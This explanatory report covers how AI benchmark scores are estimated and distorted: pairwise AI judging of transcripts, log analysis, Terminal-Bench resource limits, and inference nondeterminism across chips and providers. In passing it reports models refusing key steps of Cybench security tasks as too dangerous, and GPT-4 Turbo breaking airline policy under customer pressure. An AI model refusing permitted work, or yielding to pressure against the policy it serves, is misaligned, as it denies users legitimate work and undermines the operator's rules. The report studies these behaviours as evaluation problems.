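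The researchers simulated saturation with existing models and benchmarks, grouping the models by the half-year in which they were released. The main test had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. For each group of targets, the seven or eight models from the previous half-year served as reference models, whose abilities the methods could use. All of them were open-weight models that show their reasoning.

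The procedure was the same in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity:

1. Call an item easy if the three strongest reference models all solved it, and hard otherwise.
2. Estimate every model's ability from the hard items alone, using the two-parameter model with an allowance for guessing. For the targets, this is the number to predict.
3. Draw up to 100 easy items across the range of difficulty, and keep only the transcripts that end in a correct answer.
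4. Fit each method to the reference models' transcripts and abilities, then apply it to the targets' transcripts.

Because every transcript is correct, no method can succeed by counting mistakes.

The cheapest of the four methods measures 13 features of the text, such as its length, hedging words and number of tool calls. Another converts each transcript into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Both use a regression to relate a model's average values to its ability. The other two methods use an AI judge. In absolute scoring, the judge rates one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two correct transcripts for the same item, in both orders, and picks the one it judges to be from the more capable model. The judge was always one of the three strongest reference models, so it was older than the models it judged.

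The baseline gives every target the average ability of the reference models, which amounts to assuming that models made no progress in half a year.

Scoring transcripts separately and comparing them directly can give different results, as happened with a physics question about the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, mostly relied on a standard result, while the stronger one, GLM-5.2, derived it. The judge rated both transcripts 6 out of 10 when it saw them separately, but when it compared them, it preferred GLM-5.2's whichever came first. The judge missed a small error in GLM-5.2's derivation, so it had rewarded the presence of a derivation, whether or not every line was right.

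### From verdicts to an ability estimate

Suppose a model wins w of n verdicts against an opponent. The researchers first convert this record into log odds, adding 1 to each side so that a perfect record stays finite:

ℓ = ln((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

They then compare the reference models with one another. Their abilities are known, so these comparisons show how strongly the judge's preferences follow ability:

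ℓ = k(θ₁ − θ₂)

The slope k is the judge's sensitivity, estimated separately for each benchmark. A target's record against one reference model then gives an estimate of its ability:

estimate = θ of the reference model + ℓ/k

If a target wins 74 of 100 verdicts against a reference model of ability 0.5, ℓ is 1.02. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the ability gap is about 1.3 units, so the target's estimated ability is about 1.8.

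A judge can therefore be wrong quite often and still be useful, as long as it favours the better model more often than not. With a sensitivity of 0.2, it would pick a model that is one unit better only 55% of the time. Dividing the log odds by 0.2 would also magnify any chance error in them fivefold. The researchers gave more weight to benchmarks where the judge tracked ability closely, and dropped those where it did not favour the better model at all. They also pulled each estimate towards the reference average, so a target with no usable comparisons gets the baseline prediction.

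### Pairwise judging against the other methods

The table gives the average squared distance between predicted and measured ability for the 16 targets.

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Science | Mathematics | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| Text features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
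| Absolute scoring | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error about fivefold, with a typical error of about half a unit of ability compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. It had the lowest error in every domain, but its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps with tools and two successful attempts can look very different.

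Absolute scoring was not reliably better than the baseline. Its errors were lower in a direct comparison, but it showed no significant gain on the main test, which also counted how much each method's predictions changed when the researchers left out one reference model at a time.

With eight reference models, 100 items and each pair shown in both orders, pairwise judging can give a target 1,600 verdicts, while absolute scoring gives it 100 ratings. Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, and absolute scoring cost $2 to $7. But the extra verdicts are unlikely to explain why pairwise judging did better. With a tenth of the items, at about $6, it already beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity, and absolute scoring generally did not improve with more spending. A more likely explanation is that correct answers to easy questions all look good when a judge sees them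 one at a time.

Adding items did not always make pairwise judging more accurate either. In mathematics in early 2026, its error grew as the researchers added items, a sign that the judge was repeating the same mistake. Averaging three judges' predictions usually helped little, much as with the panels described earlier.

### What the judge needs to see

The researchers repeated the pairwise test on 40 items per domain, hiding one part of every transcript at a time.

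| Domain | Baseline | Full transcript | Reasoning hidden | Tool use hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.94 | no tools |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 | no tools |

Hiding the reasoning tripled or quadrupled the error in every domain except mathematics, where the increase was not significant. The predictions still beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity, but in science they became worse than assuming no progress. Hiding tool use made predictions worse only in cybersecurity, although tool use made up about half of the coding transcripts too. Hiding the models' ordinary messages made no significant difference in any domain.

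Transcripts from coding and cybersecurity also predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as those domains' own transcripts did, but science and mathematics transcripts did not significantly help predict coding or cybersecurity ability. An examiner who can collect only one kind of transcript should probably collect long ones that include tool use, like those from coding and cybersecurity.

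### The reasoning models of early 2025

The researchers also tested the method on earlier half-years, and it failed badly in early 2025, when reasoning models entered the comparison. In mathematics, with reference models from late 2024, the average squared error was 0.24 for the three targets without extended reasoning and 6.20 for the five with it. The method underestimated those five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With a discrimination of 1.5, an estimate 2.5 units too low implies a 2% chance of success on an item that the model actually solves half the time.

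Over all eight targets, pairwise judging had an error of 3.97, worse than the baseline's 3.41. The regression on text features had an error of 578, probably because the new models' text lay far outside the range of the text used to fit it.

The sensitivity k measures how a judge's preferences varied with ability among the reference models, and the method assumes that the same relationship holds for the targets. If the judge likes a new kind of model's solutions to easy items no better than the reference models' solutions, the new model wins about half its comparisons and its estimated ability is near the reference average, however many hard items it can solve. Checks on the reference models can't reveal this problem, because they are all of the old kind. Hiding the long reasoning text lowered the error to 3.37, still far above the error for the other targets, so the text explained only part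 of it.

Schmon argues more generally in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems trained in different ways, so examiners have to establish what a score means for each combination of benchmark and system. The same objection applies to transcripts, perhaps more strongly, because training can change a model's style without changing what it can solve.

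In the main tests, pairwise judging was no less accurate for targets far above the strongest reference model, so greater ability alone was not the problem. In science, with the reference models held fixed, the error grew the further targets were in time from those models, whether older or newer. The method seems to need reference models that resemble the target, so it is least dependable just after a change in how developers build models. In early 2025 it also made new models look weaker than they were, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety test.

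### Stricter definitions of an easy item

The main test counts an item as easy if three reference models solve it. Weaker models still fail some of these items, so their scores would still contain information that the baseline ignores. The fivefold improvement is therefore measured against a baseline that uses less information than benchmark scores could provide.

The researchers repeated the analysis with stricter definitions. The table shows the squared error of pairwise judging as a percentage of the baseline's, so 100% means no improvement.

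| Models that must solve an easy item | All domains | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest reference models | 19% | 33% | 32% | 7% | 19% |
| Six strongest reference models | 32% | 51% | 63% | 11% | 31% |
| Every reference and target model | 49% | 118% | 81% | 19% | 40% |

The last row is the closest to a benchmark on which every model scores 100%. There the fivefold gain shrinks to about twofold, and in science it disappears. The stricter rule removes the items that weaker models fail, which may be the ones where a weak model's correct solution is easiest to tell from a strong one's. It also moves those items into the hard set, which changes the ability being predicted and brings the targets closer to the reference models. The baseline then has less error, so there is less room for improvement. The gain holds up best in coding, so the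 case for using saturated transcripts is strongest there.

### Can it rank the leading models?

Predicting that new models are better than old ones is easier than ranking the new ones. The study's overall ability estimates allow a rough check, though they use all the items and so differ somewhat from the estimates it predicted. In coding, the early-2026 targets averaged about 1.3 and their reference models about 0.3. Guessing 1.3 for every target would have given a squared error of about 0.11, the same as pairwise judging. An examiner would not know that average in advance, so estimating it is useful, but the result is weak evidence that the judge could tell the eight targets apart.

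The late-2025 results are more encouraging. Those coding models ranged from −0.9 to 1.1. Guessing their true average for every model would have given a squared error of about 0.62, compared with 0.17 for pairwise judging. The method therefore seems able to separate models that are far apart. But its typical error in coding is nearly 0.4 units, and the three strongest models of early 2026 were only 0.2 units from their neighbours. Part of that error may shift all the models' estimates equally and leave their order intact, though the squared errors don't show how much.

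These figures also come from few models. The 16 targets are not independent tests, because they came in two groups that each shared reference models, and several were successive versions from the same developer. The study lists only 23 models in coding and 23 in cybersecurity, so the abilities it tries to predict are also uncertain. *Model or Scaffold* (2026) reports a warning from Jiang and colleagues that even 30 models are too few to recover item values well.

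Commercial models are harder to compare because their developers usually hide the reasoning that the judge relies on. The researchers tested pairwise judging in coding on six of these models, with reasoning hidden for all of them: Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It beat the baseline on all six. This is promising, but the baseline is easy to beat, since any method that predicted "better than last half-year's average" would probably have done the same. Coding is also the domain where pairwise judging works best, and the science results give little reason to expect the same success in science when reasoning is hidden.

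The experiment also had hard items on which to measure the reference models' abilities. If a benchmark had no hard items left, anyone using the method would need to get those measurements from another test and could not directly check the predictions. For now, pairwise judging of transcripts looks most useful as a cheap warning that two tied coding systems may differ, and a reason to spend money on harder items.

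### Reading the logs to check the score

Transcripts, often called logs, can also show whether a score is credible. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass rate alone doesn't justify three conclusions people draw from it: that the score reflects ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent acts safely along the way.

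The main example is τ-Bench Airline, in which agents serve simulated airline customers. Researchers read logs from 13 models and judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average estimated chance of succeeding on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents succeeded on all five attempts at the faulty tasks less than 2% of the time, so the faults roughly halved the gaps between models but probably changed their order little.

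Scores rose partly because the researchers looked first at tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises scores whether or not they are faulty. The case for removing them depends on the manual review, and reviewers can disagree. An Amazon team that had checked the same test agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks.

The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. On the 13 sound tasks in which customers pressed for exceptions, GPT-4 Turbo gave in and broke the airline's policy about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their success rates were roughly equal. Even from so small a sample, that difference would be useful to an airline choosing between them.

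Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-built benchmark needs log reading, because nobody can foresee every shortcut. The copied fixes in SWE-Bench Pro support this. They also answer the objection that only results matter in the real world. They argue that benchmarks are meant to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a quirk of the test predicts little.

The strongest objection is that logs are so long that AI models must read them, which brings back the problems of AI judges. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its own tests, each dozens of pages long. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specified behaviour is much easier than doing the task. In their comparison, though, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but flagged 9 sound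 ones. Both models are accurate enough to choose tasks for a person to check, but not to delete tasks automatically.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, likewise advise reading a sample of logs before automating anything. When models did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, the researchers read some of the failed attempts. In several, the model had declined a key step as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals because models phrased them in different ways. As on Humanity's Last Exam, refusals were probably lowering the scores.

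Some faults in a benchmark appear only when agents are good enough to reach them. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents try to reproduce published results from the original code. Logs from near-perfect runs revealed 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as an answer already in a file. On the corrected set of 39 tasks, the leaders were still nearly tied, with one agent at 100% and several others one task behind. Running five agents five more times each showed that they differed in how consistently they solved the same tasks. When asked how confident they were, the agents gave an average of 32%, though they succeeded 93% of the time, and none could tell its own successes from its failures better than chance.

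## Terminal-Bench: how the machine's resources change the score

An agent's log sometimes ends early because the machine ran out of memory or time, not because the model made a mistake. This mostly affects tests in which the agent installs software and runs programs, such as Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench tests whether an AI agent can do a job by typing commands into a Linux terminal. Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a non-profit that funds computing research, led its first release in May 2025. The team's early examples included building the core of the Linux operating system from source code and fitting two peaks in a spectrum of scattered light.

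*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a timed exam. The agent receives an instruction and works in a container, an isolated software environment that shares a physical computer with other containers. When the agent stops, test code checks what it left behind. Each task has a known correct solution and a budget of processor cores, memory and time.

Terminal-Bench scores depend on the test machine because the agent does its work there. Compiling a large program can take gigabytes of memory, and a slow download uses up minutes that the agent could have spent on the problem. A multiple-choice score hardly depends on the computer, apart from small numerical differences between the chips that run the model.

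### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

Software that runs containers usually takes two memory settings. In Kubernetes, a widely used system, these are called the request and the limit (*Resource Management for Pods and Containers*). The request is the amount of memory a container needs, which the system uses to choose a machine with enough to spare. The limit is the most the container may use, and the system generally kills a program that exceeds it.

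Suppose a task specifies 2 gigabytes of memory, and installing a package pushes use to 2.3 gigabytes for a second. The attempt ends there if the examiner sets both the request and the limit to 2 gigabytes, but continues if the request is 2 and the limit is 6.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports that the company's Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's cluster treated each task's resource specification as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, while the leaderboard's provider let containers briefly exceed their allocation. On Anthropic's cluster, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

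### Six resource settings

Anthropic then ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, under six settings that ranged from strictly enforced resource limits to no cap. It kept the Claude model, the tasks and the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and runs its action loop) the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (1 times the specification) | 5.8% | – |
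| Up to 3 times | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| Uncapped | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Providing up to three times the specified resources prevented crashes without detectably changing the score. According to Anthropic, most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the specification, the share of attempts that crashed fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from crashing had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest would have to come from approaches that were impossible under tighter limits, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

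The threshold at three times the limit is uncertain. A 2-point difference with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true effect of tripling the limit could be anything from a small loss to a gain of nearly 7 points. Anthropic gives no p-value for the later rise of almost 4 points, but if its standard error is similar, that rise is not significant on its own either. The experiment firmly establishes that crashes fell and that the score was higher with no limit than with the strict one, but not at what limit the score began to rise.

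Anthropic repeated the SWE-bench programming test with varying amounts of memory, on 227 problems with ten attempts each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic reports no margin of error, and with a pass rate near 75% the standard error could be as large as 1.3 points. One would expect a smaller effect than on Terminal-Bench, since repairing existing code usually needs less memory than building large programs or training models.

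### Limits that favour one style of solution

One Terminal-Bench task, `bn-fit-modify`, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables affect one another's probabilities. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

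Writing lean code and installing heavy packages are both reasonable ways to work, but the resource limit decides which of them can pass. Suppose system A solves 60 of the 89 tasks with lean code, while system B solves 58 that way and another 4 by installing heavy packages. Under tight limits A wins 60 to 58, and under generous ones B wins 62 to 60.

Anthropic did not show such a reversal between real systems. It tested mainly its own models, and says the trend seems to hold for others but that it has not tested them rigorously. The best outside evidence comes from *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, but they tested models from four developers. They ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without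 them. The table shows eight of the 13.

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 |

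The average gain across all 13 models was 5.6 points, close to Anthropic's figure, although Anthropic did not change the time limits. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits. Gupta and colleagues name five of these, which account for 5.6 points of the total score on the 89-task test. The two weakest models gained least, probably because they could not have solved those tasks even with unlimited time.

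GPT-5.3 leads Opus 4.6 with the limits and trails it without them, as in the example, but this reversal could easily be chance. Opus 4.6 gained 3.6 points more than GPT-5.3 when the limits were removed, and the standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points. Gupta and colleagues also say that their tables are not meant for comparing different companies' models. Outside testing supports the claim that limits move scores by several points, and by different amounts for different models. It is plausible that limits could also change which model ranks first, but nobody has clearly demonstrated this.

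### Time limits, busy machines and busy hours

Gupta and colleagues removed the memory and time limits together, so their results can't be used to separate the two effects. Buchanan and colleagues varied only the time limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the test, more than half of failed attempts had run out of time. The share was 68% for agents using Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 18% for those using Google's Gemini CLI.

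With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2, a plain harness from the Terminal-Bench team. Allowing up to 32 times the original time closed that gap, and it shrank the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mostly made the models slower, not less able to solve the tasks. Some small open models still levelled off at lower scores however long they had.

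A benchmark can fairly limit time if users care about speed, but every system has to work under the same limits. In September 2025, an agent called OB-1 took first place on the leaderboard with a limit of 30 minutes for every task. Most tasks allowed 5 minutes, and OB-1 had extra time on 75 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025). The maintainers removed the score. OB-1's developers reran the agent with the correct limits, and it came first again.

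There is much less evidence on parallel load. Gupta and colleagues concluded from their logs that running several tasks on one machine splits its network connection and slows the downloads that nearly every task needs, which uses up the time limit. Slow responses from the model's servers have the same effect. They write in the main text that factors like these each move scores by 5 to 10 points, but their appendix gives a figure only for removing the memory and time limits. The evidence on time of day is only anecdotal so far. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the hour, probably because its servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it did not measure by how much. It suggests spreading runs over different times of day and several days. A developer can also reserve hardware for its tests, which an outside examiner usually can't do.

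### Publishing both limits, and the 3-point rule

Anthropic recommends that every task specify a guaranteed allocation and a separate, higher kill limit, close enough together that scores at the two differ only within noise. Publishing both numbers takes almost no effort and lets other people reproduce the conditions. But a small experiment has so much noise that almost any pair of limits would pass this test. It would be safer to fix a tolerance in advance, such as 1 point, and run enough attempts to rule out a larger difference.

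Examiners should also publish how they count crashes. If 57 of 100 attempts succeed and 6 crash, the score is 57% when crashes count as failures and 60.6% when the examiner leaves them out. Gupta and colleagues count every crash as a failure. Leaving crashes out can overstate a system's ability if, as Anthropic found, most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.

Anthropic also advises distrusting leads of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their setups. It bases this threshold on a spread of just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, plus a sampling error of 1 to 2 points. The threshold is a sensible minimum, but differences in setup can also produce larger leads. The spread between the extreme settings was 6 points, and Gupta and colleagues found gains of up to 11.9. They also report that most developers publish Terminal-Bench scores from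 runs with the limits on, while the published scores for Alibaba's Qwen models come from runs without them.

Running the systems on matching machines isn't enough to make a small lead meaningful. The version in use in late 2026 has 66 tasks, so a 3-point lead is a difference of two tasks. With three attempts at each task and scores near 50%, the total scores of two systems would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A task-by-task comparison would need a smaller difference. The rule covers only the uncertainty from the setup and a well-sampled score. For a test this small, the choice of tasks is often the bigger problem.

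### How newer versions set the budgets

In version 2.0, task writers set the budgets from their own use of resources, and some were too tight even for the reference solution. Version 2.1, from May 2026, repaired 28 tasks, eight of which had resource or environment faults. Where a budget was too small, the team raised it to at least about 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. This guarantees enough resources for the reference solution, but an agent that has to explore may need much more than an expert who already knows the answer.

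By then the test was also becoming too easy. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September. Version 3.0, released in July with 74 harder tasks, spread the leading models' scores out again. Claude Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 points on 3.0, according to the Terminal-Bench team. But GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 effectively tied on 3.0, at 34.4% and 33.8%.

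Version 4.0 followed in August. The maintainers ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources and chose budgets that did not affect the scores, as Anthropic had advised. Every task now allows 8 hours, and the Terminal-Bench team reports that the leading models rarely or never run out of time. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, devised the method and ran the calibration, so Terminal-Bench's adoption of the method does not independently confirm the study. Any change to the agent's resources now requires a new major version and new runs, which should stop people from comparing scores earned under different budgets.

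The problem of enforcing memory limits is only partly solved. Harbor's *Managing Resources*, the documentation for the software that runs Terminal-Bench, describes a single memory value for each task. The person running the test chooses whether that value is a reservation, a ceiling, both or neither, and the automatic setting follows the cloud provider's default. Choosing both recreates the strict setup in which Anthropic's containers kept crashing. Two people can therefore run identical task files under different memory rules. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* states how many attempts each agent gets and that a timeout scores zero, but not how Artificial Analysis enforces memory limits.

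*Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test in which agents speed up existing programs, reports much more. It names the processor, gives the range of cores and memory, and sets an 8-hour limit. It excludes runs that an outside service interrupted, but if the agent itself runs out of memory, the test scores whatever the agent had finished.

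## The same model on different chips and providers

The computer that runs the model can change its score too, even on a test that involves no programs or tools. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Two machines running the same weights can give different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero. Some of these differences come from rounding and are nearly random. Others come from compressed weights, wrong settings or faulty software, and shift the score the same way on every run.

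### Why identical weights give different answers

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 + 10²⁰ rounds to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a model adds up many long lists of numbers. A graphics chip, or GPU, may split a list among its cores and then combine the partial sums. How it does this depends on the type of chip, the number of chips that share the model, and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

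The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. At temperature zero the model picks the most likely token, so the two answers diverge at that word. The rest of each answer builds on a different beginning, and the model may end up trying a different method.

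Longer answers are more likely to change. If one token in 1,000 changes, a 100-token answer will differ about 10% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer more than 99% of the time.

### How far the scores moved

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 easier ones) and three sets of programming problems. They ran each model at temperature zero under 12 setups, which combined two types of Nvidia chip (L40S and A100), two or four chips, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They ran every setup in BF16, in FP16, which rounds a little more finely, and in FP32, a much more precise 32-bit format. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 setups.

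| Model | AIME score, BF16 | AIME score, FP32 | MATH500 score, BF16 | AIME answer length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 0 | 1.0 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 0 | 1.6 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0.8 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0 | 0.9 points | 119 tokens |

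The first two models reason at length before answering, and their scores and answer lengths varied most. A standard deviation of 9.2 points means the model must have solved at least six more of the 30 problems in its best setup than in its worst. The effect looks larger on AIME because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's score barely changed.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the models repeatedly at temperature 0.7 and averaged the scores. Across six setups in BF16, the two reasoning models' average AIME scores had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5 points with 16 runs, and 0.4 and 0.9 points with 64 runs. If a model's chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, as in Miller's example, chance alone would give standard deviations of 1.9 points with 16 runs and 0.9 points with 64. Rounding therefore seems to add random variation here that repeated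 runs average out.

For one model, the spread in FP32 was exactly zero even at temperature 0.7, presumably because the same random seeds produced the same answers everywhere. Shared seeds make a result repeatable but no more accurate, since every laboratory gets the same lucky or unlucky run. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues' compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which takes 34% less memory than FP32.

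### Other people's requests

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces these differences to changes in batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. When a GPU has many requests, each core can do a whole sum by itself. When it has few, it splits each sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of additions. The study also shows that a common explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. The same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave an identical result 1,000 times in a row.

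Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. Thinking Machines had made little effort to optimise the fix, so the slowdown could shrink. For a benchmark, the extra time would often be better used for more runs, unless somebody needs to reproduce an exact transcript.

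This fix does not make different types of chip produce the same text. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared three types in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, using three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, the text differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of the problems in a benchmark. LayerCast cut this to about 0.5% at most. The researchers' own program, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. It removed the differences in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, left one problem with differing text in the twelfth, and ran 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Different text often leads to the same final answer, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much scores differ.

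Cooper and colleagues describe two other tools from 2026. LLM-42 checks fast output against a rerun that does additions in a fixed order, then redoes whatever doesn't match. Hawkeye reproduces a GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, about ten times more slowly.

They also found that some apparent differences between chips came from a change of date in the prompt. Software wraps each message in a chat template, standard text that shows the model who is speaking, and the template for Llama 3.2 includes the day's date. When a set of runs went past midnight, the new date alone caused up to 38% of problems to give different text on different chips.

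### Settings that the software changes

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same and changed only the inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its text. They compared five popular engines with a standard reference. The largest gap was 16.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Reference engine | Ollama |
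|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.5% | 61.9% |

Two hidden defaults in Ollama explain most of this. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised Llama's score by 8.3 points and DeepSeek's by 7.4. Ollama also penalised repetition, which is a handicap in step-by-step mathematics. Turning off the penalty raised DeepSeek's score by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7. Qwen's template has no start marker, and its score hardly changed.

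Rounding accounted for smaller differences in both directions, and no engine was best for every model. Readers usually can't check which engine a researcher used. Among 2,257 recent papers that ran models locally and published no code, only 36% named the engine.

### Providers that serve the same model differently

The largest open models need expensive hardware, so most people rent them from a provider. *Token Arena* (2026) lists 19 ways to rent gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model, and records the numerical precision of each. A provider can save money by compressing the weights or shortening the context window, the amount of text a model can use at once.

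Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that context windows, speed and error messages varied between providers of the same model. Some providers reported success but sent back an empty reply or an error message. A test program that doesn't check for these would mark them as wrong answers. The researchers' company sells a service that chooses between providers, so it has an interest in finding differences, but other groups report similar faults.

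Epoch AI calls the provider the biggest source of variance in benchmark results, especially for open models. It ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and counted failed requests as wrong answers. Some providers rejected requests because of heavy traffic, and others cut answers off below the length they advertised. gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, which several providers did not allow. Epoch AI reached some providers through OpenRouter, which forwards requests. The reasoning-effort setting did not transfer correctly from OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, so low, medium and high effort all scored the same there.

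Providers also served a recent model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than an established one. People most want to test a model in its first weeks, so early rankings can make a new open model look weaker than a commercial one that its developer serves itself.

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, checks how well other companies run them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, such as a search engine. It measures how closely the provider agrees with Moonshot's own service about when to call one, and what share of the calls have a valid format. These are some of the results for Kimi K2 0905 in November 2025:

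| Provider | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 84% (with its own earlier run) | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

Repeated runs on Moonshot's own service give matching results only 84% of the time, because the model's choices are partly random. That makes 80% a sensible pass mark, and Groq and Nebius fall clearly below it.

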